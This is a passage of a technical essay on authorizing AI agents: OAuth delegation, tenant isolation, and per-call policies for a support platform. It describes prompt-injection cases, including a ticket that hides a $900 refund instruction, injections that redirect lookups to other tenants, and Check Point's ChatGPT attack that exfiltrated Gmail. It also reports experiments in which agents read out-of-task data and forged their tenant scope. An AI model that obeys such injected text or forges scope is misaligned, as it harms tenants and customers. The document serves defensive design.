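The standards for longer chains are unfinished. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications offer useful parts but no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across token types. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, find a similar gap in preserving and validating a chain over successive exchanges. They propose six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. Both are individual drafts, so a platform that needs verifiable chains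 today will have to agree on the details with each tool server.

### Agent identities in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft has built accounts for agents into Entra ID. An "agent identity" has an ID and a display name, and can have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. According to Microsoft, it has no credentials of its own, because credentials belong to the "blueprint", a template from which an organization creates all its agents of one kind. Microsoft's example is a sales assistant that several sales teams deploy separately. An administrator can disable all the assistants or withdraw a permission from them at once, because they share a blueprint.

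Microsoft lists three ways an agent can act: on behalf of a signed-in user, as itself, or through a user account made for it, for instance so that it has its own mailbox. In the first case, the user is the token's subject and the agent identity is the actor, which matches Jones and colleagues' definition of delegation.

Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, from its documentation for Azure in China, sets out the steps of the first mode. If tenant 7's agent ran on Entra, they would be:

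1. Dana signs in to the console, which gets a token whose audience is the blueprint and sends it there.
2. The blueprint presents its own credential to Entra, names the agent identity it wants to use and receives an exchange token.
3. The agent identity sends Entra both the exchange token and Dana's token.
4. Entra checks that Dana's token was meant for the blueprint, and that the exchange token belongs to the same blueprint and names this agent.
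5. Entra returns a token for the tool.

This uses a different OAuth grant type from RFC 8693, but it also combines proof of the user with proof of the agent.

Dana can't consent to the agent identity's permissions herself, because agent identities can't open an interactive login. An administrator has to approve the permissions on the blueprint, and the agents inherit them. This avoids a lot of consent pages when there are many agents, but agents that share a blueprint also share its permissions. If a tenant has one agent that only reads tickets and another that pays refunds, it should probably create two blueprints so that the ticket reader doesn't inherit refund permission.

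A stolen blueprint credential may affect every agent identity under that blueprint, according to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026). Each agent identity works only in the organization's directory where it was created, but a blueprint can serve many organizations. If the support company used one blueprint for all 50 tenants, a single stolen credential could put 50 agents at risk. Microsoft advises against using client secrets for blueprints in production and prefers managed identities, whose credentials Azure stores and rotates automatically.

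Rules for agents may also fail to cover some of their calls. According to Entra Diff's *Agent Id*, a third-party log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, Conditional Access policies for agent identities don't apply when an agent acts on a user's behalf, because the user is the subject. If that is right, an administrator who uses such a policy to block a misbehaving agent would stop its night runs but not the runs Dana starts. Administrators could test this in a few minutes, and should do so before an emergency.

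### Enterprise-managed authorization for MCP

Both exchanges so far rely on an authorization server that accepts proof of both Dana's and the agent's identities. Outside tool servers often have their own authorization servers, which have no record of Dana or the agent. In the standard MCP flow, Dana would have to log in and approve access at each one. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that constant prompts lead people to approve requests blindly.

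Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) describes an extension that moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the service where staff already sign in. An administrator enables a tool server once, and employees get access according to their groups and roles. Underneath is a signed token called an ID-JAG, which Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define. Suppose tenant 7 connects an outside delivery-tracking tool:

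1. Dana signs in through her employer's identity provider, and the client receives an ID token, which proves who she is.
2. The client uses token exchange to ask the identity provider for an ID-JAG. It names the tracking company's authorization server, and can also name the tool and the scopes it wants.
3. The identity provider checks the administrator's policy. If Dana and this client may use the tool, it returns an ID-JAG.
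4. The client presents the ID-JAG to the tracking company's authorization server and authenticates itself. The server checks that it is the audience and that the ID-JAG names this client.
5. The server applies its own policy and issues an access token, which the client uses to call the tool.

Two organizations can now refuse or narrow the request. Dana's employer decides whether she should have the tool at all, and the tracking company still controls what its tokens allow. The ID-JAG can also carry Rich Authorization Requests, which describe permitted actions in more detail than scopes.

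However, the employer's control may take effect slowly. In the draft's examples, an ID-JAG lasts 5 minutes but the access token lasts 24 hours. If Dana's employer removes her access five minutes after the tracking company issues such a token, she could keep using the tool for another 23 hours and 55 minutes, unless something else revokes the token. These are only sample values, and a tool that can spend money should use a much shorter access token lifetime. The draft advises the tool's authorization server not to issue refresh tokens, so that the client has to return to the identity provider once its ID-JAG has expired.

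The draft also does little to identify the agent. An ID-JAG may include an *act* claim and the client may send an actor token, but Parecki and colleagues leave the processing of actor tokens to future extensions. They warn that a client could combine a valid user token with an unrelated actor token and so overstate the actor's authority. For now, the tracking company can normally expect to learn that the call is for Dana and which client made it, but not which agent is behind the client.

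The Model Context Protocol project declared the extension stable on June 18, 2026, but the extension depends on the ID-JAG specification, which was still an IETF working draft in its May 21 version. That version expires on November 22. ID-JAG builds on another draft, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Parecki, Schwenkschuster and colleagues, 2026), which one IETF reviewer marked "Not Ready" in May. Details could therefore still change, and implementations of the extension will probably need some maintenance.

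Adoption was narrower at first than the announcement suggested. The announcement listed Okta as the first identity provider, Claude and Visual Studio Code as clients, and seven companies with tool servers, including Atlassian. On the same day, Okta (2026) called its part a beta program, and Atlassian described its support as a private beta. WorkOS, which sells login software, has since reported that the extension is generally available in Claude, with Datadog, Notion and Slack added. A tenant that uses an identity provider other than Okta should check that it supports the extension before planning around it.

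### Should agents have permissions of their own?

Some designers want an agent to inherit its user's permissions. The best reason is that an agent with no permissions of its own can't give Ben access he lacks. Surapani and colleagues treat the human user as the source of legitimate authority, so every later action should trace back to something a person delegated. With inheritance, administrators also don't have to review a second set of permissions, which tends to become outdated as agents multiply.

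The best reason to give an agent its own permissions is that Dana's employer chose hers with Dana in mind. She can look up any of 10,000 customers because she is a trained employee who handles perhaps 30 cases a day and would notice a strange request. An agent with the same permission could read all 10,000 records in a night, and text in a ticket can influence what it looks up. If the agent has a separate identity, her employer can give it fewer permissions than she has, and an administrator can switch it off without cutting off her access.

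The intersection rule resolves much of this dispute. The agent has its own identity and its own set of permissions, A, but it may do only what both A and Dana's permissions allow. This answers the worries about escalation and excessive authority. A still has to be maintained, though with four tools that is a small job.

People still disagree about whether an agent should ever do something its user can't. Hardy's compiler had to record usage statistics in a directory where its users couldn't write. Similarly, Ben's agent might need to check a fraud list before recommending a refund, although Ben isn't allowed to read the list. A strict intersection of the agent's and Ben's permissions would forbid this. Giving the agent its own access to the list would allow it, but Ben might then get the agent to reveal the contents with a carefully worded request.

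It seems better to put the extra permission in a tool. A check_fraud tool could read the list with its own credential and return only "yes" or "no". Ordinary code then controls what Ben can learn, and the model never sees the list. This approach can probably handle most cases where an agent appears to need more authority than its user has, if someone is willing to write the tool.

### Runs with no user present

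When an agent runs overnight without a user, there are no user permissions to intersect with its delegated scopes. Those scopes only cap what the agent can do on a user's behalf, so they give it no access on their own. Microsoft recommends using the agent's own identity for scheduled tasks and monitoring, and says an administrator approves the permissions in advance. The log correctly identifies the agent as the actor, but a user's permissions no longer limit what the agent can do.

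The platform could instead keep a refresh token from Dana's last session and let the agent continue in her name. Jones and colleagues allow an authorization server to issue a refresh token during a token exchange if the client needs access while the user is away, and Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow supports refresh tokens for background work. This keeps the agent within Dana's permissions. But she approved access for the work she was doing then, and the log would link her to refunds made while she was asleep. The job might also stop when she leaves the company or, worse, continue because nobody revoked the token. A refresh token makes sense for finishing a long task that Dana started, but not for a job that runs every night.

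For a permanent job, the platform can replace the missing user with a record of what somebody approved. Let J be the set of calls approved for this particular job. The rule becomes

c ∈ J ∩ A ∩ T ∩ P

Whoever approves J should hold every permission in it. Otherwise, Ben could schedule a nightly job to pay refunds that the agent refuses to pay when he asks directly. The platform should repeat this check before each run, because the approver may have changed positions since. Entra's sponsor field records whom to contact about an agent, and Microsoft offers workflows that reassign sponsors automatically. But Microsoft doesn't describe any rule limiting an agent to its sponsor's permissions, so the field can't replace this check.

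On the support platform, refunds wait until morning, so J needs only ticket reading and customer lookups. When a customer is charged twice, the night agent can still find both payments and prepare a draft refund. In the morning, Dana checks the customer and the amount and approves the draft. The runtime then exchanges her current token for a one-minute refund token, and the payment server logs the refund as made by the agent on Dana's behalf.

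## Keeping tenants apart

Dana's one-minute refund token lists her, the agent, the payment server and the scope "refunds.create". None of these specifies whose customers she may refund. The token also has a tenant claim, but it only helps if the server uses it when looking up a record.

### One changed number

Suppose the support platform numbers the tickets of all 50 tenants in a single sequence. Tenant 7's agent has a token with the scope "tickets.read" and sends two requests:

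```http
GET /tickets/70412      (a ticket from tenant 7)
GET /tickets/70413      (a ticket from tenant 31)
```

The scope doesn't specify whose tickets the agent may read, so only the ownership test can stop the second request, as with Dana's request for run 4812. Suppose the server skips that test and runs this query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE id = 70413
```

The agent receives a complaint from another company's customer. This doesn't take an attacker, because the model might get a digit wrong. The repaired query has one more condition:

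```sql
SELECT * FROM tickets
WHERE id = :ticket_id AND tenant_id = :tenant_from_token
```

The model supplies the ticket number, and the server takes the tenant from the verified token. If the ticket belongs to another tenant, the query finds nothing, and the server should return the same "not found" error as for a number that doesn't exist. Otherwise a hostile tenant could use the errors to learn which tickets exist. The search_customer tool also needs to filter by tenant, even though it takes no record number, because a search for "Smith" would otherwise cover all 500,000 records.

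Platforms need this check even when their identifiers are long, random and hard to guess, because identifiers can leak through browser histories or other faults. Dify is an open-source platform for building AI applications, with a hosted version that many organizations share. *DifyTap* (Shani and Zaban, 2026) describes a Dify endpoint for previewing uploaded documents that checked only whether the file was a document. Anyone with a console account, which was free on the hosted version, could read the first 3,000 characters of any tenant's document if they had its identifier.

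A query that combines two tables needs to filter both by tenant. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani et al., 2026) describes a hotel-management system in which a booking at one hotel could point to a guest record created by another. In the worst case found, 15.72% of the rows in one relationship pointed to another tenant's records. A query limited to one hotel's bookings could therefore return guests' names and contact details from another hotel's records.

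With dozens of tools, somebody will eventually forget the condition, so it is better to enforce it below the tools. Baig and colleagues compare two ways to do this. The database can give the application access only to filtered views, so that a query on an underlying table fails. Or every query can go through one module that adds the condition. The module is easier to introduce, and their production system used it, but any code that opens its own database connection can still read every tenant's data.

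### Asana's MCP server in 2025

Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on May 1, 2025, so that customers could connect AI assistants to their projects. On June 4 it found a bug that could have shown one organization's data to users in another. In a notice to customers quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana said the exposure covered "projects, teams, tasks, and other Asana objects" within the permissions of the person using the server. Lee Neely explains in an editor's note in SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) that users could reach the types of data they were allowed to see, but from other customers. Apparently, the limits on data types still worked when the separation of tenants failed.

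The bug appears to have been there since the release, so the exposure probably lasted about five weeks. Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that the bug affected roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. This figure probably counts customers who could have been affected, because Asana notified every organization with a user of the MCP server. Asana said the bug did not result from a hack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organization's data.

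Asana took the server offline when it found the bug, and notified customers on June 16. In the meantime, it wrote only that the server was "undergoing maintenance" in a status notice preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). The server returned on June 17 with all connections reset, so each customer had to reconnect manually. Asana also asked customers to delete any data they had received that wasn't theirs, which is hard when an AI assistant may already have included another customer's task in a summary.

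### The tenant identifier from sign-in to log

When Dana starts a run, her tenant's identifier has to reach every component that stores or fetches something for it. Each component should get the identifier from a verified token or from a record that trusted code made from one:

| Stage | Who sets the tenant | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | The authorization server, from the platform's records | Dana could choose her own tenant |
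| Run | The agent API, from Dana's verified token | She could start a run as tenant 31 by editing the request |
| Tool call | The authorization server, in the delegated token; the tool server reads it there | A customer's ticket could steer the model to another tenant |
| Stored memory | The storage service, on every write and every lookup | The agent could save or fetch notes under another tenant |
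| Log | The service that handles the call, from the token | One tenant's calls could appear in another's log |

An agent that runs at night has no user token, so its own token must identify the tenant. This is one reason to register a separate client for each tenant's agent. During token exchange, the authorization server should refuse the request if the user's token and the agent's token are for different tenants.

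Many tools take the tenant as an argument, as in search_customer(tenant, name), and check that the caller may access that tenant. This is reasonable for a conventional program, whose code determines which tenant it names, but an injected instruction can change which tenant an agent names.

For Dana, who works for one tenant, the check would still hold. But suppose Priya works for an outsourcing firm that answers tickets for tenants 7, 12 and 31, and her token covers all three. If a ticket at tenant 7 contains an injected instruction to look up customers at tenant 12, the check passes because Priya may access tenant 12. In Baig and colleagues' notation, what an attacker can reach through principal p is

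Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for every tenant t in E(p)

where E(p) is the set of tenants p may access and Rows(t) is tenant t's data. One injected ticket therefore puts 30,000 records at risk in Priya's run, although she was working on only one tenant's tickets.

Baig and colleagues tested this in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 of the trials, the agent had a plausible pretext for reading data outside its task, and the tool accepted a tenant argument that the server validated correctly. The agents attempted the read in 26 of these trials, and the server returned the data every time. When the researchers removed the argument, the agent could no longer make such a request through a tool call. However, in 12 of 56 trials the agent bypassed the tools by forging the tenant scope, which was stored where the agent could change it. The trials were designed to tempt the models, so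 26 out of 41 is a poor estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. The 12 forgeries are a clearer reason to keep the tenant identifier out of any file, variable or header that the agent can change.

Users like Priya still need a way to select a tenant. Baig and colleagues suggest a tool that lists the tenants a user may access, and the server then validates the choice. This keeps the agent within Priya's three tenants, but if the model chooses among them, an injected instruction can still influence the choice. It seems safer for Priya to choose a tenant in the console before the run starts and receive a token for that tenant alone.

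The code that reads the identifier also needs care. Baig and colleagues designed their gateway to discard any identity header that the client sends. During development, they found that their software treated digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, as equivalent to ordinary digits, so several group names that looked different to an administrator would have given access to the same tenant.

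Internal services should not assume that an earlier component has checked the tenant. Dify's plugin service took the tenant identifier from an internal web address and relied on another component to fill it in and validate it. Shani and Zaban found that they could reach the service without logging in and supply the identifier themselves. At the time this exposed little more than performance data, but any endpoint added later could have exposed more.

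Logs deserve the same protection as the records they describe. Dify lets developers send traces, which contain an application's messages and the model's responses, to an outside monitoring service. The endpoints for configuring this didn't check which tenant owned the application. An attacker could:

1. sign up for a free account on Dify's hosted service;
2. open another company's public chatbot and read its application identifier from the token that Dify supplied;
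3. set the attacker's own monitoring account as the destination for that application's traces;
4. receive every later message and response.

Shani and Zaban write in their summary that this required no authentication, but according to their technical account and *CVE-2026-41947*, the entry in the US vulnerability database (NVD), the attacker needed an account. The difference is small because registration is free. Shani and Zaban reported the first of the four faults they found in December 2025, and Dify released a partial fix, version 1.14.2, on May 19, 2026. According to NVD, that version fixed the tracing fault. Shani and Zaban, who work for a security vendor, don't report any attacks that used the tracing fault.

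### Shared components that mix tenants

**Connector credentials.** A connector links an agent to an outside service, such as a payment provider. Using one key for the whole platform is a design fault on a multi-tenant service, though it is the easiest arrangement. The provider sees all the tenants as a single customer, so it can't catch the platform's mistakes in keeping them apart.

Suppose instead that each tenant has its own account and key at the provider, and the payment server selects the key according to the tenant in the verified token. If the agent asks for a refund to one of tenant 31's customers during tenant 7's run, the server uses tenant 7's key, and the provider refuses because it finds no such customer in that account. This gives the platform a second check, run by another company, that works even if the payment server's own check is missing. If a tenant has no key, the call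 should fail, because falling back to a shared key would bring back the original problem for tenants whose set-up is incomplete.

**Vector stores.** Agents often search old tickets and manuals in a vector store, which represents each passage as a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. A search ranks passages by similarity to the query, regardless of who may read them. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) put 300 documents from three invented tenants in one store and sent 300 queries for other tenants' material. Without an authorization check, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one passage that the user wasn't allowed to see. With the check, none did. The high rate is partly due to the test's design, because each query asked for something that only another tenant had, but it still shows that ranking alone provides almost no separation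 between tenants.

The check also stopped all 90 prompt injection attempts, 62% to 80% of which had succeeded without it. It added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer.

A store that filters by tenant only after searching can also miss the right passages. To return five passages, one store that Arceo and Narsing tested fetched the 25 closest matches and then discarded those of other tenants. With 100 passages in the store, this found all the right results, but with 50,000 it found only 0.2% of them, because other tenants' passages had taken nearly all 25 places. On the support platform, where 50 tenants have similar complaints, a set of 25 candidates might contain, on average, half a passage from the right tenant. Nothing leaks, but the agent is nearly useless, and a developer under pressure may loosen the filter. A store that applies the tenant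 filter during the search avoids this problem.

**Caches.** If the platform saves answers to common questions, tenant 31's staff could receive tenant 7's answer to "What is our refund policy?" The cache key should therefore include the tenant, and also the user for anything that depends on permissions. Model servers may also save computation by reusing intermediate results when two prompts begin with the same text. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, cites research that found prompts leaking between tenants through such sharing. Timing could reveal a prompt, since an unusually fast response suggests that somebody else has already sent the same text. A database filter doesn't prevent this, and Arceo and Narsing explicitly exclude timing and cache attacks from their guarantee. Separate caches for each tenant would prevent these leaks but save less computation.

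**Conversation memory.** A thread number can expose a stored conversation just as a ticket number can expose a ticket, so each lookup needs the tenant condition. Arceo and Narsing also warn about conversations that keep old context without rechecking permissions at each turn. If Priya switches from tenant 7 to tenant 12 mid-conversation, tenant 7's customer records are still in the model's input, and the agent could quote them in an email for tenant 12. Checking later tool calls can't remove those records, so changing tenants should start a new conversation with an empty memory.

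**Background jobs.** A queued job runs after the request that created it has ended. If the queue stores only "summarize ticket 70413", the program that runs the job has to determine which tenant the job belongs to, and it often uses an account that can read everything. The agent API should record the tenant in the job when creating it, and the program should then obtain a token for that tenant's agent only.

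Reused database connections cause a related problem. Some systems record the current tenant on the connection, and if the next job receives that connection before it is reset, its queries return the previous tenant's rows. The queries and the log both look correct. Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for every request, which took 638 milliseconds, compared with 30 for a typical query. Their connection ran through a VPN, so the delay would probably be shorter on other systems. They now think it is worth reconsidering reusing connections and resetting them each time, but they haven't built this.

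### Three ways to separate tenants

The support company could run everything as a shared service that relies on the tenant claim, give each tenant its own credentials, or give each tenant its own infrastructure.

| Design | Cost for 50 tenants | One missing tenant check exposes | One stolen connector key exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service with a tenant claim | Lowest: one set of servers and keys | Up to all 50 tenants | Up to all 50 tenants |
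| Credentials per tenant | 50 keys per connector to issue, store and replace | Up to all 50 in the platform's own database, but one at an outside service that checks the key | One tenant |
| Infrastructure per tenant | Highest: 50 sets of servers to run and update | One tenant, unless the fault is in something still shared | One tenant |

The table's entry for the middle design covers the theft of one key, not of the store that holds them all. Anyone who can read that store has every tenant's keys, so the store needs the strictest access rules on the platform.

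Most of the cost of full separation comes from duplicating resources that sit idle. If the company offers two models, separate infrastructure requires 100 model endpoints, while a shared service requires two. Arceo and Narsing argue that tenants can safely share a model as long as the platform checks every document before it enters the prompt. Their argument doesn't apply to models fine-tuned on one tenant's data.

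Data can also pass between tenants on separate infrastructure if they share a service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a flaw that the security company Check Point found in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran each account's code in its own container, and the containers couldn't connect to one another. But they could all reach an internal service for installing software and attach notes to the items it stored. One account's container could read notes left there by another's.

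In Check Point's demonstration, the attacker left instructions there and gave the victim a prompt that told ChatGPT to check them. ChatGPT then fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and sent it back by the same route. OpenAI has since closed this route.

Tests of separated systems can miss leaks through vector-store credentials and shared logs. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports that no attack prompt extracted another tenant's data from a system that gave each tenant a separate container. That experiment covered only prompts, so leaks through those two routes need their own tests.

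For the support platform, separate credentials for each tenant and shared models seem the best choice. Software can easily manage fifty keys per connector, and separate keys prevent one stolen key from exposing every tenant. The platform's own database would remain the weak point, so the database itself should enforce the tenant condition. A tenant with medical or financial records might reasonably pay for its own database.

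### The platform's own administrators

The support company's engineers sometimes need to see why a tenant's agent has failed. If they have a standing role that can read every tenant, none of the checks above limits them, because they are allowed to see everything they request. Baig and colleagues define a system as confining a principal if it returns only data from that principal's tenants. If an attacker stole 500,000 records through an administrator with access to all 50 tenants, the system could still meet this definition. Arceo and Narsing exclude insiders with access to the infrastructure from their threat model.

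Giving such an administrator an agent makes this worse. Suppose an engineer asks a diagnostic agent why a run failed at tenant 12, and the agent reads the related ticket. If the ticket contains an injected instruction, whoever wrote the instruction can now influence a program that can search all 50 tenants.

The company can avoid most of this by giving engineers control-plane roles that don't allow access to customer data. An engineer who needs to see a ticket would request access to one tenant for, say, an hour, with a stated reason and a colleague's approval. The authorization server would issue a token with that tenant's identifier, so the ordinary checks would apply to the engineer and to any agent the engineer uses. The tenant should be able to see the access in its own log.

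Some work, such as billing or backups, involves every tenant. Ordinary programs with fixed behaviour can do it, and if an agent needs the results, a tool can return totals without the underlying records. Agents therefore rarely need a cross-tenant role.

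## Checking each call: policies finer than roles and scopes

With a tenant check in place, Dana's refund token no longer works on other companies' customers. But until it expires after one minute, it still allows a refund of any size to any of tenant 7's 10,000 customers. Her employer would prefer a rule such as "refund at most 200 dollars, to the customer on this ticket, once". In the delegation rule, such a limit belongs in P, the set of calls that the tenant's policy permits, but neither a role nor a scope can express it.

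### Why more scopes don't help

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the operator, which is the tool, from its operands, the values passed to it. The scope "refunds.create" covers only the operator. The 200-dollar limit and the customer restrict the operands, and "once" depends on what has happened before.

A platform could define narrower scopes, such as "refunds.up_to_200", but Sharma and colleagues give three reasons why these are of limited use. First, the number of scopes grows quickly. If tenant 7 needed one for each combination of five bands of amounts and 10,000 customers, it would have 50,000 refund scopes. Second, any band allows larger refunds than most cases in it require. Third, the right value may depend on data from another service. For example, the agent may learn the size of a duplicate charge only by looking up the customer's payments.

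The platform could instead ask Dana to confirm every call with its exact values, but that would bring back the problem of too many prompts. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for legitimate actions, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

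### Three ways to write the refund rule

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) bases its decision on attributes of the caller, the action, the object and the circumstances. A policy engine is a program that evaluates such rules separately from the application. Two common choices are Cedar, a typed language for rules that permit or forbid, and Open Policy Agent (OPA). In Cedar, tenant 7's rule might look like this:

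```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent-07",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Ticket
)
when {
  resource.tenant == principal.tenant &&
  context.customer == resource.customer &&
  context.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.amount_cents <= 20000 &&
  resource.refund_count == 0
};
```

Cedar refuses a call unless a "permit" rule matches it, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides any permit.

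The rule is only as reliable as the values it receives. The model proposes the customer and the amount, and the rule tests both. The ticket, like the tenant identifier, must not come from the model. It comes from the run's record, which the agent API wrote when Dana started the run.

"Once" is the hardest part to enforce because the engine keeps no state between calls. It relies on "refund_count", and if two calls arrive together, it might read a count of zero for both. The payment server therefore has to check the count and record the refund in a single database transaction. With that check in place, the last line of the Cedar rule mainly prevents attempts that the server would reject anyway.

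Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), an extension of OAuth, puts the details into the request for a token. The client describes what it wants in a structured object, and the authorization server can include the approved version in the token:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "refund",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "ticket": "70412",
    "customer": "c-118",
    "max_amount": "200.00",
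    "currency": "USD",
    "max_uses": 1
  }]
}
```

The platform has to define the "refund" type and most of its fields, and the payment server has to enforce them. An outdated server that reads only scopes would ignore the "refund" object, so it is safer to leave the "refunds.create" scope out of any token that carries one. The server would then refuse the call.

Sharma and colleagues object that every value must be known when the client requests the token, so a task with many steps again needs a separate approval for each call. For refunds, this seems only partly right. The ticket and its customer are known at the start of the run, and a maximum can limit the amount. But the object above can't require the refund to equal the duplicate charge, so an attacker could raise a 48-dollar refund to 200 dollars.

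The platform could also issue a token for one task. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares four arrangements. The first uses a valid token with no limits on actions or resources, and the second uses a token that lists the actions and resources permitted for one task. The third adds DPoP, which makes the client sign a proof for each request with a private key, and the fourth sends each request to OPA. A reviewed file lists the permissions for each task, and the model cannot write or extend them.

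The DPoP version passed all eight planned checks, including those for a stolen token used without the key and for a replayed proof. DPoP protects against a thief but not against an injected instruction, because the runtime holds the key.

These methods work well together on the support platform. The token can specify the ticket and expire when the run ends, while the Cedar rule checks the customer, the amount and the number of refunds.

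### An allowed call and a refused one

Suppose Dana starts a run on ticket 70412. Customer c-118 paid 48 dollars twice, and the ticket also contains a hidden instruction to refund 900 dollars to customer c-902. The legitimate call goes through the policy enforcement point like this:

1. The model proposes issue_refund with customer c-118 and 48 dollars.
2. The enforcement point stops the call before anything leaves the runtime. It takes the agent and tenant from the verified token, and the ticket from the run's record.
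3. It fetches the ticket's customer and refund count from the platform's database.
4. It sends all of this to the policy engine, which returns "permit".
5. The runtime exchanges Dana's token for a refund token and sends the call.
6. The enforcement point logs the decision together with the values behind it.

If the model then follows the hidden instruction, its second call goes through steps 1 to 4, and the engine compares the values again:

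| Condition | 48 dollars to c-118 | 900 dollars to c-902 |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket belongs to the agent's tenant | Yes | Yes |
| The customer is the one on the ticket | Yes | No |
| The amount is at most 200 dollars | Yes | No |
| The ticket has had no refund | Yes | No |
| Decision | Allowed | Refused |

The enforcement point also has to refuse the call when the policy engine returns no usable decision. The OPA setup in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* refuses any call for which the decision is missing or malformed.

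The rule has a gap, because the customer on a ticket may be the attacker. If c-118 writes a persuasive complaint about a charge that never happened, the rule allows a refund of up to 200 dollars. Giving a simple rule the right data often works better than writing a cleverer rule, so the tenant could close this gap by having ordinary code find duplicate payments and store the amount with the ticket, and then requiring the refund to match it.

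### Filtering what comes back

Refusing bad calls doesn't help when a permitted call returns too much data. A lookup of c-118 might return a home address and a card number that the agent doesn't need for the refund, and an injected instruction could then cause the agent to put them in an email.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement point that also filters the response. It uses Cedar to permit or forbid calls, and further rules remove records and fields or hold a call until someone outside the agent approves it. The data owner writes the main policy. Whoever builds an agent can add a second policy, but it can only reduce what the first one allows.

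They tested a prototype with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work, in 3,621 trials. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data entered the model's input, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%.

The share of requests that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of the lost work had depended on data the agents should not have seen, so Millstone and colleagues also measured the share of tasks that the agents completed both usefully and safely. That share rose by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). The researchers all work for Redpanda, a data company, and the prototype is based on the company's production system, so an independent test would be welcome.

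The remaining failures show that filtering what an agent reads does not stop it from inferring protected information. Four answers contained an exact protected value that was never in the model's input, because the model worked it out from other information. In another trial, the number of rows left after filtering revealed information.

### Rules that a model writes for each task

A tenant can write one refund rule by hand, but a general-purpose assistant may get a different kind of request every few minutes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the policy from the user's request. Each rule allows or forbids a named tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules, starting with the "forbid" rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

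The request alone may not contain enough information. If Dana asks the agent to settle ticket 70412, the policy can allow reading that ticket, but the customer is unknown until the agent has read it. Progent therefore updates the policy during the run:

1. After a tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need to change. It doesn't see the tool's result at this point, so injected text in the result can't influence the decision.
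2. If a change may be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that can settle logical questions about the rules, looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not.
4. If there is none, the new policy takes effect. Otherwise the change needs approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

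A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Reducing the maximum refund from $200 to $48 passes this test, but adding customer c-902 fails it, no matter how convincing the injected text was. A person can decide whether to approve each expansion, or a setting can accept or reject all of them.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks and injection attacks, using GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB (Agent Security Bench), it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. When other models wrote the policy, attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 5%.

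The solver blocked nothing in the main tests, because Shi and colleagues had set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The reduction in attack success came from the policies that the model wrote and the code that enforced them. The first policy alone, without any updates, had already reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read any text from strangers.

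The solver is beneficial in other settings. Rejecting every expansion gave the lowest attack success rate of the automatic options, and no attack succeeded with a careful human reviewer. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to review.

Attacks succeed less often against newer models, even without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. All of these models are now more than a year old, so the rate without Progent could be quite different for a current agent.

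Other systems control which tools an agent can use, not which arguments it can pass to them. *ToolSelf* (2026) says that AgenTRIM, by Betser and colleagues, trims and validates the set of available tools according to the current state of the task. On the support platform, this could hide issue_refund until the agent had looked up the customer. That would leave fewer tools for injected text to misuse early in a run, but it couldn't enforce a 200-dollar limit on refunds once the tool was available.

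Shi and colleagues tested a simpler filter, in which a model chooses the tools once before the run. It let through more attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate work, because it could only remove a tool or allow every call to it. Filtering again at each step might restore some of the lost work, but the remaining tools would still accept any arguments.

### Permissions on resources and parts of web pages

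*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) has people grant permissions and focuses on describing the resources precisely. An application's developers arrange its resources in a tree, such as years, months and days for a calendar. In a dashboard, a user then grants permission for an action on part of the tree, such as writing to October 2026. In a company, a supervisor could grant the permissions.

When the agent makes a call, AC4A works out which resources it needs and subtracts the ones the user has granted:

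remaining = needed − granted₁ − granted₂ − …

AC4A allows a call only if the granted permissions cover everything the call needs. It checks each action separately, so permission to read can't satisfy a need to write. For instance, if the support agent needs to read two of c-118's orders and Dana has granted access to only one, AC4A refuses the call.

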